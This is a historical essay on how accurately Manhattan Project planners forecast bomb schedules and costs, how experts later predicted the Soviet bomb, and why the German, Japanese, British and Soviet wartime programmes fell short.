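At a meeting on 16 January 1942, members of the uranium section in Washington estimated when each production method would give results. Smyth later wrote that these forecasts were "no more than guesses", since the members had hardly begun to work out how to apply their data to a production plant.

Two months later, Bush was more encouraging in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942). The bomb now looked more powerful than he had thought in October, and it seemed to need less material and to be more certain to be produced. He left the schedule unchanged and warned that the way to full accomplishment was "still exceedingly difficult". In his attached report he expected completion in 1944, and in June he and Conant narrowed that to early 1944.

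In June the planners thought a bomb needed 5 to 10 kg of material, but by December they wanted about 25 kg for an efficient explosion. A factory meant to supply one bomb a month therefore had to produce 2.5 to 5 times as much material. The planners had also hoped to narrow the four production methods to one or two within six months, but had dropped only one.

### Three dates with three levels of confidence

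The *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Bush signed for the Military Policy Committee on 15 December, gave the chances of producing one bomb a month by three dates rather than predicting a single date. It gave an "extremely small" chance of starting before June 1944, a "somewhat better chance" before January 1945, and a "good chance" by the end of June 1945.

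The programme set off its first device in July 1945 and had two more bombs ready in early August, so it missed the last of these dates by about two weeks. But the report's opening summary gave the "best estimates" as the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. Someone who read only the summary would have expected bombs about six months too soon. The committee's detailed forecast gave only a modest chance of having them by then.

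The committee also made its forecast conditional on the project getting the highest priorities for materials, equipment and workers. It called prediction "absolutely impossible" without them, and thought the resulting delays might make the project not worth continuing for wartime use. The project met this condition only in part, because until July 1944 Groves had top priority for individual orders but not for the project as a whole.

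The committee reported that competent physicists put the probability that a uranium-235 bomb would explode at 95 percent or better, and that they could become more certain only by assembling enough for an explosion, about 13 kg. It thought that a firm answer for a plutonium bomb would require about half a kilogram of plutonium, which it hoped to have early in 1944. Hanford's plutonium came about a year later than that, but physicists had already learned much of the answer in 1943 from measurements on tiny samples.

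The predicted date then hardly moved for eight months. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt to expect a bomb in early January 1945, though he warned that the date could shift either way. In August the Military Policy Committee still suggested autumn 1944 or 1 January 1945, according to *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995). At that point no plant had enriched uranium on a production scale, nobody had a satisfactory barrier for gaseous diffusion, and Los Alamos still expected to use a gun design for the plutonium bomb.

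### What Groves knew by late 1944

A year later Groves could extrapolate from the output of working plants. The electromagnetic plant had been producing enriched uranium since early 1944. By the end of that year, measurements and field trials had removed most doubts about the gun-type uranium bomb, and Gosling writes that this was the bomb that would meet the 1 August deadline Groves had given General Marshall, the Army chief of staff.

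The main uncertainty left for this bomb was how fast Oak Ridge could produce uranium-235. By Ord's figures, the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium enriched to 80 percent, or about 51 kg of uranium-235. A plant producing 100 grams a day would need 17 months to make that much. At the rate Oak Ridge had reached by the end of the war, it would take two months. In 1942 nobody knew which of these rates Oak Ridge would come closer to.

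Groves was less successful at predicting when the plutonium bomb would be ready. Its implosion design was still experimental. A memorandum sent to him in May 1944 suggested that, with luck, Los Alamos could build an implosion bomb equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT or more by the end of the year. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum of 23 April 1945 to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, Groves (1945) wrote that scientific difficulties had ended his later hope of having one in late spring. His date for the uranium bomb was holding at the time.

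By then Groves had an approved design and a supply of plutonium. He told Stimson to expect an implosion test in early July, and bombs of this type every ten days from the latter part of August. The test took place on 16 July, and the first implosion bomb was used in combat on 9 August. His forecast of the bomb's power was much less accurate. He predicted 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, at most a third of what the Trinity device released. In *The Test*, his report on the explosion, Groves (1945) called it successful "beyond the most optimistic expectations".

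The last forecasts were made only days ahead. On 24 July, Groves (1945) expected in *Plan of Operations* that the uranium bomb would be ready between 1 and 10 August. On 10 August, Groves (1945) reported that the factories had gained four days and that another implosion bomb should be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August, a week earlier than planned. Japan surrendered on 14 August, before that forecast could be tested.

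The two bombs arrived three days apart, which was probably more of a coincidence than Ord suggests when he credits "very accurate timetabling and prediction". In April 1945 Groves expected the uranium bomb around 1 August and usable implosion bombs two to four weeks later. Before that, he had hoped the implosion bomb would be ready first. In 1943 the planners expected a bomb by January 1945, but Germany surrendered before one existed, which counts against Ord's claim that they also judged how long the war would last.

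Groves also helped make his forecast for the uranium bomb come true. He had promised Marshall a date and could spend whatever was needed to meet it, as he did when he added the thermal diffusion plant. An outside observer with the same information but no control over the budget might have been less accurate.

### What each side expected of the other

According to Gottstein, Heisenberg's group had forecast by 1941 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Germany still assumed this in 1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, and it never went beyond what Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, calls exploratory work.

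The German forecast was right for the war in Europe, even about the United States, which tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The forecast was partly self-fulfilling in Germany because it discouraged the country from building the plants needed to make a bomb.

The German physicists seem to have assumed that if Germany could not make a bomb in time, nobody else could. The evidence is indirect, mainly Heisenberg's disbelief at the news of Hiroshima. He would probably have been less surprised if he had thought the Americans might be well ahead.

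American officials also judged Germany's programme by their own, but reached the opposite conclusion. In December 1942, based on the American schedule and the difficulty of the work, the Military Policy Committee thought Germany highly unlikely to have a usable bomb in 1943. It added that Germany might be six months or a year ahead because it had started in 1939, but admitted that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". Makhijani recounts that in August 1943 the committee feared that if the war went on too long, Germany might get the bomb first and the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows". In late 1944, American intelligence officers established that the German programme had made almost no progress.

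Each side was well informed about its own work but knew very little about the other's. The Americans assumed that Germany had also decided to build a bomb, and the Germans apparently thought the United States, like them, had decided not to try.

### Forecasts of the cost

The cost estimates were less accurate than the forecast dates. In this table, the actual costs for single plants are the amounts Hewlett and Anderson counted as "plant" up to the end of 1945, excluding operating costs.

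| Estimate made | By | For | Estimate | Outcome | Outcome ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Uranium-235 plant | £5 million ($20 million) | At least $870 million | Over 40 |
| November 1941 | Compton's Academy committee | Isotope separation | $50–100 million | At least $870 million | 9–17 |
| May 1942 | Conant | Five methods taken to production | $500 million | $1,890 million for the whole programme | 3.8 |
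| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Whole programme | $400 million | $1,890 million | 4.7 |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Gaseous diffusion plant | $150 million | $456 million | 3.0 |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Plutonium plant | $100 million | $339 million | 3.4 |
| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | Heavy-water plants | $20 million | $16 million | 0.8 |

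The multiple of 40 for the MAUD plant comes from Ord. He describes the plant as able to make ten bombs a year, but the MAUD Committee wrote of 1 kg of uranium-235 a day, enough for three of its small bombs a month. Oak Ridge was producing about 0.85 kg a day at the end of the war, which is roughly comparable, so the error was about as large as Ord's figure. Some of the error reflects the American decision to build several kinds of plant when the British had proposed one.

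The British estimate of running costs was even further off. Ord compares the committee's estimate of $1.4 million per bomb with an actual cost of about $97 million, 70 times as much. He notes that the American bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 as the British had planned, so the cost per kilogram was about 13 times the estimate. His $97 million also divides all the operating costs up to the end of 1945, including those of the troubled first months, among only three bombs.

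Bush passed the $400 million estimate to Roosevelt, and Wellerstein puts the final cost at a round $2 billion, five times as much. The committee had warned that it could not estimate the cost "even approximately". The gaseous diffusion plant cost three times its estimate, and even that understates the error, because Groves later dropped the part that would have done the final enrichment. The electromagnetic plant cost about 30 times its first estimate of $10 million, but that estimate was for a much smaller plant, which the committee already expected to enlarge. The heavy-water plants cost less than estimated. They used a process that chemists had recently worked out, so there was less left to discover during construction.

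Cost estimates were still poor in 1945, unlike the forecasts of dates. Groves told Stimson in April that the project had spent $1,493 million by the end of March and would reach $1,950 million by the end of June. According to Hewlett and Anderson's monthly figures, it had spent only about $1,755 million even by the end of August. This time Groves's estimate was too high, though he may have been counting some commitments as well as payments.

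Secrecy made it easier to exceed the cost estimates. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the project before a congressional committee would be ruinous, and Wellerstein writes that the funds grew as the work proved harder. Groves could therefore spend more to avoid delays. If he had been held to $400 million, he would almost certainly have missed his deadline by far more than a week.

### The same experts on the Soviet bomb

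After August 1945, several of the same people forecast how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. This should have been easier, because they now knew that a bomb worked and how to make one. The historian Michael Gordin collected their forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and they can be compared with the date of the first Soviet test, 29 August 1949.

| Forecast made | By | Forecast | Implied date | Years too late |
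|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | Three years for the science and five for the industry with a major effort; seven to ten at a peacetime pace | 1950–1955 | 1–6 |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years for any other country | 1950–1965 | 1–16 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | Six years | 1951 | 2 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 1960–1965 | 11–16 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | Five years | 1951 | 2 |
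| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | At least four years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952–1970 | 3–20 |
| September 1948 | Central Intelligence Agency | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–1953 | 1–4 |

Groves gave three answers within about two months, ranging from 5 years to 20, and each was conditional. The 20 years applied if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, and the 5 years if a powerful country made an all-out effort and cared little about security. None of his ranges included the four years the Soviets actually took, and each answer was further off than the last. A few months earlier, he had predicted to within a week when his own bomb would be ready.

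Groves had more secret information than anyone else on the list, and it seems to have misled him. He knew that the United States and Britain controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but not that uranium was much more common than people thought. He also doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could support the industry needed to build a bomb. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but failed to allow for Stalin, who could overcome them by imposing hardship on civilians that no American planner would have considered. In Gordin's account, the physicists came closer partly because they paid less attention to those obstacles.

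Gordin also points out that forecasters often didn't say what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean the time to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. People also tended to keep the same estimate as time passed, giving five years in both 1945 and 1948. When many experts gave that number, they seemed to confirm one another even if they meant different things.

American officials underestimated how long their own bomb would take and then overestimated how long the Soviet one would take. They had imagined each of their own methods working more or less as intended. When the people who had run the American programme judged the Soviet one, they could imagine it meeting all the difficulties they had met.

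### Which forecasts people remember

The early sceptics wrongly doubted whether a bomb could be built. Fermi gave a chain reaction a ten percent chance, and Bohr thought a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. The early planners Bush and Conant were confident that it could be built but underestimated how long it would take. Groves told Stimson that in December 1942 the planners had expected at least one of their three main production methods to prove unworkable. All three worked but took longer than planned.

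Fermi's and Bohr's doubts do not show that experts in general are too sceptical about new technologies. People repeat their remarks because the bomb worked. If it had failed, the same remarks would look sensible, or nobody would have recorded them. The best-known versions of both remarks also date from years later.

Compton's forecast of May 1941 was the most accurate of the early ones, though it is much less famous. It is not good evidence of foresight either, because his committee was still thinking about slow neutrons.

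Written schedules are more reliable evidence than remembered conversations, but the officials who wrote them were usually asking for money or priority, which gave them a reason to promise a bomb in time for the war. Later summaries can also omit forecasts that proved wrong. When Smyth paraphrased parts of Bush and Conant's June 1942 report for the public in August 1945, he included their view that the plants could start "soon enough to be of military significance" but left out their forecast that the bomb would be ready in early 1944.

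## 1939–1945: the German, Japanese, British and Soviet programmes

Five powers worked on atomic weapons during the Second World War. In 1939 they all started from the same published physics, including the discovery of fission, the French neutron counts and Bohr and Wheeler's theory. That June, the German physicist Siegfried Flügge explained the subject in a popular article. According to *SWU for You and Me* (2009), he calculated that splitting all the uranium in a cubic metre of uranium oxide would release as much energy as Germany's power plants produced in 11 years.

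Ord calls the five programmes "something of a natural experiment" because so many countries attempted the same thing. The countries differed greatly in how much effort they put into it, but also in the wars they were fighting.

### Germany starts first

Germany had an official uranium project almost six months before Roosevelt's committee first met. After a talk on fission at Göttingen in April 1939, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry about it. His letter reached Abraham Esau, head of the national standards bureau, who held a conference in Berlin on 29 April. The conference recommended securing the country's uranium and banning its export.

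A rival project began at almost the same time (Reed, 2020, *Piles of piles*). On 24 April the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to tell the War Office that nuclear physics might lead to very powerful explosives. The Army gave the matter to Kurt Diebner, its expert on nuclear physics. When war broke out in September, the Army ordered Esau's bureau to stop and took his uranium.

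That month the Army also recruited Heisenberg to work out the theory. It took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and put Diebner in charge, although the staff wanted Heisenberg. The two men later led separate groups of reactor experimenters.

### The graphite error

For their reactors the Germans considered the same two moderators as the Americans, graphite and heavy water. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested a sphere of Siemens graphite, the purest carbon that German industry made in large quantities. They measured how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them, a distance called the diffusion length (L), and used it to calculate the absorption cross section:

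σₐ = 1 ÷ (3N²σₛL²)

Here N is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σₛ is the cross section for scattering. They got 9.2 millibarns. Bothe burned some of the graphite and measured the ash to find out how much of this came from impurities. They accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, which left 7.5 for the carbon itself. Heisenberg had predicted 3, and the theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that no reactor could work above 7.8. Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable as a moderator.

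After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe for the decision to give up graphite, and said that air between the blocks had spoiled Bothe's experiment. Many histories, including Reed's, repeat some version of this story. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) simulated the experiment with modern software and concluded that there cannot have been much air, because even 1 percent would have more than doubled the neutron absorption.

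They found two other mistakes. Bothe used a scattering cross section of 4 barns (the modern value is 4.93), which made the absorption look about a fifth too high. He also missed the boron in the graphite, because much of it escaped as gas when he burned the sample. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that seven atoms per million, with a trace of cadmium, more than doubled the graphite's absorption.

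The Americans used nearly the same wrong scattering value. Park and colleagues corrected the figures of both countries:

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX graphite, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT graphite, used in the Chicago reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe); 4.9 (Chicago) | 3.2 |

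Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon but roughly right about the graphite he had. At 7.7, a reactor would have been too close to Höcker's limit to work at a practical size.

The Americans nearly gave up graphite too. Fermi's first measurement of carbon's neutron absorption, in April 1940, gave 3.0 millibarns, but Park and colleagues think this was so close to the modern value only because of errors in his method. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe's experiment, Fermi burned a sample of his own graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped, but the manufacturer's physicist told him this was unlikely. The problem eased only in the winter of 1941–42, when physicists learned that a Pennsylvania refinery produced petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, with unusually little boron. By May 1942, graphite made from this coke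 had raised k to 0.995.

Germany had no such supply. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and afterwards relied increasingly on coke from coal, which the steel industry also needed. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen identified the boron in April 1941, but Bothe apparently never heard of this directly, since the Army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them. The Army knew about the boron by February 1942 but still rejected graphite, because it thought making purer carbon was "practically impossible".

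This is good evidence that a shortage of suitable material decided the matter, and not only a mistaken measurement. It is weaker evidence that Germany could not have found better graphite. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Nobody in Germany had the money or priority that the Americans used to take over a manufacturer's production.

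### Heavy water from Norway

Heavy water is a better moderator than carbon. Höcker calculated that a given mass of uranium would multiply neutrons ten times as much in heavy water as in carbon. But heavy water was hard to get in sufficient quantity. The main producer was Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian company that made it at a fertiliser plant with its own hydroelectric power.

In March 1940, weeks before Germany invaded Norway, a French intelligence officer persuaded Norsk Hydro to let France have its entire stock of heavy water, 185 kg. *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998) describes how the officer booked himself and his cargo on two flights. German aircraft forced one to land in Hamburg, but he was on the other. When France fell that summer, two of its physicists took the heavy water to Britain.

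Germany captured the plant, but Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted its supply of heavy water. In 1942 Heisenberg's group thought a working reactor would need about five tons, but their largest experiments used about 1.5 tons.

### The review of 1942 and the meeting with Speer

By late 1941 the German advance on Moscow was failing and the war economy was under strain. On 5 December Erich Schumann, who oversaw the project for the Army, told the institutes that uranium research was justified only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future. Park and colleagues link this demand to Pearl Harbor as well as Moscow, but if Reed's date is right, Schumann wrote two days before the Japanese attack. At a conference on 16 December the Army decided to cut its funding and hand control of the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. A formal Army review followed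 in February 1942.

In early June Heisenberg, Hahn, Harteck and Diebner met Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, and several military leaders. Heisenberg described the military uses of fission but said that Germany could not produce a bomb, because it had no method of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer approved a few building projects, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor. According to Gottstein, Speer saw the reactor as a possible source of electricity.

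Within two weeks of that meeting, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants, although the United States had not enriched uranium on a large scale either. His government paid to try several methods at once, despite much the same gap in knowledge that the German government had treated as a reason to stop.

Germany continued some work on isotope separation. Harteck and Groth developed centrifuges, and *SWU for You and Me* says the Germans made considerable progress under difficult conditions. It also mentions an allegation that Groth's machines produced 18 kg a year of uranium enriched to 15 percent. A year's output would contain 2.7 kg of uranium-235, so even if the allegation is true, the machines would have needed about 19 years to collect as much of the isotope as the Hiroshima bomb contained.

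### Reactor experiments to 1945

German scientists built about 20 experimental piles, compared with about 60 in the United States. These were some of the main ones:

| Pile | Date | Uranium | Moderator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg (Harteck) | May–June 1940 | 200 kg of oxide | 15 tons of dry ice | Measurements only |
| Leipzig L-IV (Heisenberg and Robert Döpel) | May–June 1942 | About 750 kg of metal powder | 140 kg of heavy water | More neutrons out than in |
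| Gottow G-III (Diebner) | Late 1943 | 240 metal cubes, 560 kg | 590 kg of heavy water | 6 percent more neutrons out than in |
| Berlin B-VI (Heisenberg) | Spring 1944 | Metal plates, up to 2,100 kg | 1.5 tons of heavy water | No chain reaction |
| Haigerloch B-VIII (Heisenberg) | February–April 1945 | 664 metal cubes, about 1.5 tons | 1.5 tons of heavy water | Close to a chain reaction, by the builders' estimate |

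In the middle of 1942 the Germans were not far behind the Americans. The Leipzig pile was producing extra neutrons by June, and in July Fermi's group first measured a neutron multiplication factor (k) above 1, calculated for a pile of unlimited size. But the Leipzig pile exploded on 23 June when hydrogen released from the surrounding water caught fire, and Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped.

Progress after that was slow. Diebner's cubes gave better results than Heisenberg's plates, but Heisenberg kept using plates until late 1944. From the summer of 1943 Allied bombing drove the institutes out of Berlin, and the last pile ended up in a wine cellar in Haigerloch, a village in southern Germany. Its builders estimated that it would have to be 50% larger to sustain a chain reaction. Italian engineers calculated in 2009 that its k was only about 0.85. The gaps between the cubes were 5 to 8 cm,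 but neutrons need about 11 cm of heavy water to slow down fully.

None of the German piles had proper control rods. Heisenberg believed that a reactor would stabilise itself at about 800°C, and at Haigerloch the only safeguard was a lump of neutron-absorbing cadmium to throw into the pile. American troops captured the village on 23 April 1945.

### Why Germany did not build a bomb

People who blame scientific error usually point to the graphite, or to Rose's claim that Heisenberg thought a bomb needed tons of uranium-235. Ord adds that the German programme apparently never considered a fast-neutron bomb. One of its theorists, Paul Müller, wrote a 1940 paper on a uranium explosive that used water to slow the neutrons. But Meyer and Schwarz argue that Heisenberg must have had fast neutrons in mind when he specified almost pure uranium-235. In early 1942 the Army estimated the amount needed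 for a bomb in kilograms rather than tons, which also counts against the idea that a miscalculation deterred it.

Müller's career is better evidence of the project's priority. He and Höcker were graduate students who together did most of the theoretical work on reactors. The Army conscripted both. Heisenberg got Höcker back in the spring of 1942, but by then Müller was dead.

Emigration is another common explanation. From April 1933 Hitler's government forced Jewish professors out of their posts. Todorov writes in *Werner Heisenberg* that Max Planck, the country's senior physicist, protested to Hitler in person and achieved nothing. Two pro-Nazi Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, campaigned against relativity and quantum mechanics in the name of "German physics". Frisch, Peierls, Bethe, Szilard, Wigner and Teller had all worked in Germany before 1933, and all later worked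 for the Allies.

Emigration was a serious loss to Germany, but the physicists who stayed were good enough to keep up with Fermi until mid-1942. Emigration may have mattered more because it gave Britain and the United States scientists who feared a German bomb and kept pressing their governments to act, whereas Germany had no comparable group.

Reed emphasises organisation, along with money, priority and staff numbers. The project passed from Esau to the Army and back to Esau, and then in January 1944 to the physicist Walther Gerlach, who let the two reactor groups keep working separately. But most of this confusion came after the meeting with Speer, as did the bombing, so neither can explain the decision of 1942. The American programme was also badly organised until late 1941, and it recovered once the government decided a bomb was worth having.

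The journalist Robert Jungk argued in 1956 that Heisenberg had moral objections and secretly prevented a bomb he could have built. Powers later thought he killed the project for similar reasons. Heisenberg did not claim this himself. According to Gottstein, he told Jungk in a letter that he would not like people to think he had resisted Hitler, and Jungk left this out when he printed part of the letter. Reed thinks the German scientists came up with the moral explanation at Farm Hall, after they learned how far behind they were.

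Heisenberg's visit to Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 does not settle the matter. By Gottstein's account, based partly on a 1969 conversation with Heisenberg, Heisenberg wanted to ask whether physicists everywhere might agree not to build atomic weapons. He spoke so indirectly that Bohr broke off the conversation and suspected him of wanting help with a German bomb. The most detailed records of both men's accounts date from many years later.

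Gottstein thinks Germany made a practical judgement that a bomb would take too long and cost too much to affect the war. The timing of the 1941–42 reviews and the advice to Speer support this view, as does an October 1941 letter in which Heisenberg told a friend that using atomic energy for large-scale destruction was fantasy for the time being. Gottstein adds that the decision relieved Heisenberg because it spared him from choosing whether to build a bomb for Hitler. If so, Heisenberg may have had scruples but never had to act on them.

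The judgement was also sound. If Germany had approved full-scale plants in June 1942 and kept up with the Americans, it would have had a bomb about two months after it surrendered. The decision's weakness was that nobody in Germany had closely studied the cost of a bomb.

### Japan

Japan's Army began its project in 1941 under Yoshio Nishina, the country's leading nuclear physicist, who had built an accelerator and a cyclotron at the RIKEN institute in Tokyo. The Navy supported a separate project at Kyoto under Bunsaku Arakatsu, who planned to use centrifuges. Ord puts the Japanese effort at about 100 researchers.

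Both projects aimed to obtain uranium-235. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, a physicist who was a student in wartime Japan recalled attempts to separate it using magnetic fields and thermal diffusion. The researchers gave up thermal diffusion before the war ended, and no method got beyond laboratory experiments.

Even a working method would have been of little use without uranium, and Japan had no good source of ore. By Ord's figures, the United States used about 10 tonnes of natural uranium for each uranium-235 bomb and about 500 tonnes for its plutonium programme. Japan was also short of electricity, which separation plants need in large amounts.

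### Britain

In the summer of 1941 Britain had a better plan for a bomb than anyone else. That autumn the government set up an organisation to carry it out, led by Wallace Akers of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and given the deliberately meaningless name Tube Alloys. But the plant for separating uranium would have taken workers, steel and power from the rest of the war effort, and German bombers could have reached it. It would also have cost far more than the MAUD Committee had expected.

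The reactor work ran into the same difficulty. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, the physicists who had brought the French heavy water to Britain, continued their experiments in Cambridge. By 1941 they could predict that three to six tons of heavy water would sustain a chain reaction. ICI planned to produce it in Britain, but the British shelved the plan and asked the United States for supplies instead.

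Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in October 1941, but the British still thought they were ahead and responded coolly. By mid-1942 the British wanted a merger, but the Americans needed them less and soon restricted what they shared. The Cambridge team hoped to move to Chicago, but the Americans objected that some of its members were citizens of enemy countries and that it had links with ICI, a competitor of DuPont. The team went to Montreal in early 1943 instead.

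Canada had a heavy-water plant under construction at Trail, British Columbia, but the US government was paying for it. In November 1942 the head of Canada's research council asked for the plant's entire first-year output, about six tons, for the Montreal team. Waltham writes that a rift followed between the Montreal and American groups.

Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement, under which neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Britain sent many of its best people to the American project, including James Chadwick, Frisch and Peierls, and gave up trying to build its own bomb during the war. The team in Canada built a small heavy-water reactor, the first to operate outside the United States, which started on 5 September 1945, three days after Japan formally surrendered.

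### The Soviet Union

Soviet physicists began official work on uranium in 1939. Ord notes that they and the British were the only groups that definitely worked out for themselves that a bomb needs fast neutrons. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the government gave the work a much lower priority, and most of the physicists turned to other war research.

Soviet intelligence learned of the MAUD Committee's findings that same year. In 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. The secrecy that Szilard had worked for hid the project's results, but it also alerted Flerov to the project's existence.

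In September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered work on uranium to resume, and in February 1943 it set up Laboratory No. 2 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Ord counts about 20 scientists and 30 support staff there in 1943, when the Manhattan Project was already hiring tens of thousands of people.

Kurchatov had the help of excellent spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked with Peierls, went to Los Alamos with the British and passed on details of the bomb. Soviet agents were less successful in Canada. The physicist Alan Nunn May gave them a sample of uranium-233, another fissionable isotope, but *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) concludes that they obtained nothing there directly relevant to weapons design.

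The laboratory could at first do little with this information. According to an August 1945 report by Kurchatov and his colleague Isaak Kikoin, quoted in *Sobolev of the Euler School* (Kutateladze, 2008), it started without premises, equipment, staff or uranium, so its work consisted mainly of studying secret foreign material, checking it by calculation and doing a few experiments. It could begin its own research only after it received more support in late 1944 and early 1945. By August 1945 its leaders thought they knew enough to design plants for gaseous diffusion and for both kinds of reactor.

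Other evidence supports Kurchatov and Kikoin's account of these shortages, although they had some reason to stress them because they were explaining slow progress to Stalin. The Soviet Union was so short of uranium that, by Kurchatov's estimate, stocks captured in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. Nagamiya writes that Stalin ordered a rapid expansion only after the Potsdam Conference, which ended in August 1945, so for most of the war the Soviet Union had almost no programme that could use its detailed information about the American bomb.

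### The five programmes compared

| Country | Official start | Size | Main routes | Furthest point by August 1945 | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1939; full-scale plants approved June 1942 | 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944; $1.75 billion | Three methods of separation; graphite reactors | Three bombs exploded | Slow start; technical problems |
| Germany | April 1939 | Two small reactor groups and several institutes | Heavy-water reactor; centrifuges | A pile that could not sustain a chain reaction | Judged too slow for the war; poor graphite; little heavy water; bombing |
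| Japan | 1941 | About 100 researchers | Isotope separation | Laboratory experiments | Lack of uranium and electricity |
| Britain | April 1940 | Research teams; no production plants | Gaseous diffusion; heavy-water reactor | Merged with the US programme; reactor in Canada almost ready | Cost; bombing; other war work |
| Soviet Union | 1939; restarted 1943 | About 50 people in 1943 | Reactors; gaseous diffusion | Stolen designs and early experiments | Invasion; lack of uranium |

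The United States was the only country that spent heavily and the only one with a bomb by 1945, but the table cannot show that spending was the reason. It also had the largest economy, plenty of uranium and factories out of reach of enemy bombers, and these advantages made it easier to commit the money. Five countries are too few to work out how much each difference between them mattered, because there are at least as many differences as countries.

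The programmes also influenced one another. The British showed the Americans that a bomb was feasible and then joined them, the Soviets copied from both, and fear of Germany drove the Allied work from the start. French physicists had been among the leaders, but France hardly appears in such comparisons because Germany defeated it in 1940. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, quoted by Waltham, had little doubt that the French would otherwise have achieved the first chain reaction.

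The comparison shows that neither knowing the physics nor starting early was enough to produce a bomb. All five countries knew the physics in 1939, the Soviet Union later had much of the American engineering as well, and Germany started early. But the comparison is weak evidence of how often a crash programme would fail, because only the United States attempted one at full scale, and it succeeded.

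Comparing the first three years of the American effort with the last three removes some of these difficulties. The United States had the same universities, industry and safety from bombing throughout the war, but by Ord's count it spent over a hundred times as much in the second period. Nearly all the construction, and every bomb, came in that period. This comparison is still imperfect, because by 1942 the Americans also had plutonium and the British analysis, neither of which had existed when they started.

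## What could have made the interval shorter or longer

The six years and seven months between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test depended on facts of nature, on when people learned those facts, and on how much effort governments made. The facts of nature could not have been different. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.5 neutrons, and a bare sphere of the isotope becomes critical at 46 kg. At the end of the war Oak Ridge was producing about 0.85 kg a day, so it could make 46 kg in under two months. If the critical mass had been 40 tonnes, Perrin's figure for uranium oxide, the same plants would have needed almost 130 years, and ten times as many plants would still have needed 13.

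People could have learned these facts earlier or later, though, and governments could have tried harder or less hard.

### If physicists had recognised fission in 1934

Segrè wrote in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that fission would have been easy to find in 1935 if anyone had grasped the importance of Ida Noddack's suggestion. He had been in Fermi's group in Rome, which nearly found fission by accident. The group put uranium in front of a detector, bombarded it with neutrons and looked for alpha particles. To block the alpha particles that uranium gives off naturally, they covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil, which also stopped the fission fragments. Teller claimed in *Edward Teller*, an extract from his memoirs, that if Fermi had forgotten the foil even once, fission would have been discovered years earlier.

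Segrè was less sure, because he could not say whether the group would have understood the huge pulses that fission fragments produce. Paul Scherrer's group in Zurich apparently saw such pulses and blamed them on a faulty detector.

Theory also misled physicists, who thought that an incoming neutron knocked a fragment directly out of the nucleus. Pearson (2015) calculates that, on this view, a uranium nucleus was 10⁴⁵³ times as likely to emit an alpha particle as to split into equal halves. Bohr did not propose until 1936 that the whole nucleus shares the neutron's energy, an idea Meitner and Frisch later needed to explain fission. *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* (Sime, 2015) points out that chemists made a false assumption too. They expected the elements beyond uranium to behave like transition metals, and one of the fission products does. Someone could still have identified barium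 without any theory, as Hahn and Strassmann did, but 1934 looks like the earliest possible date for the discovery, not the most likely one.

Funding Szilard might not have helped either. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the researcher Katja Grace asked the historian whether money would have led Szilard to discover fission. Wellerstein doubted it, because Szilard was better at ideas than experiments and planned to start with elements far from uranium.

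Teller thought that if fission had been known in 1933, Germany and the Soviet Union would have been well advanced by 1939, and the United States would probably not have been first to build the bomb. His date is slightly too early, since nobody bombarded uranium with neutrons until 1934. By then Teller and many of the other refugees who later worked for the Allies had already left Germany. Meitner was still there, and Fermi was still in Italy, so German science was less depleted than in 1939, but the difference was smaller than one might expect over four years.

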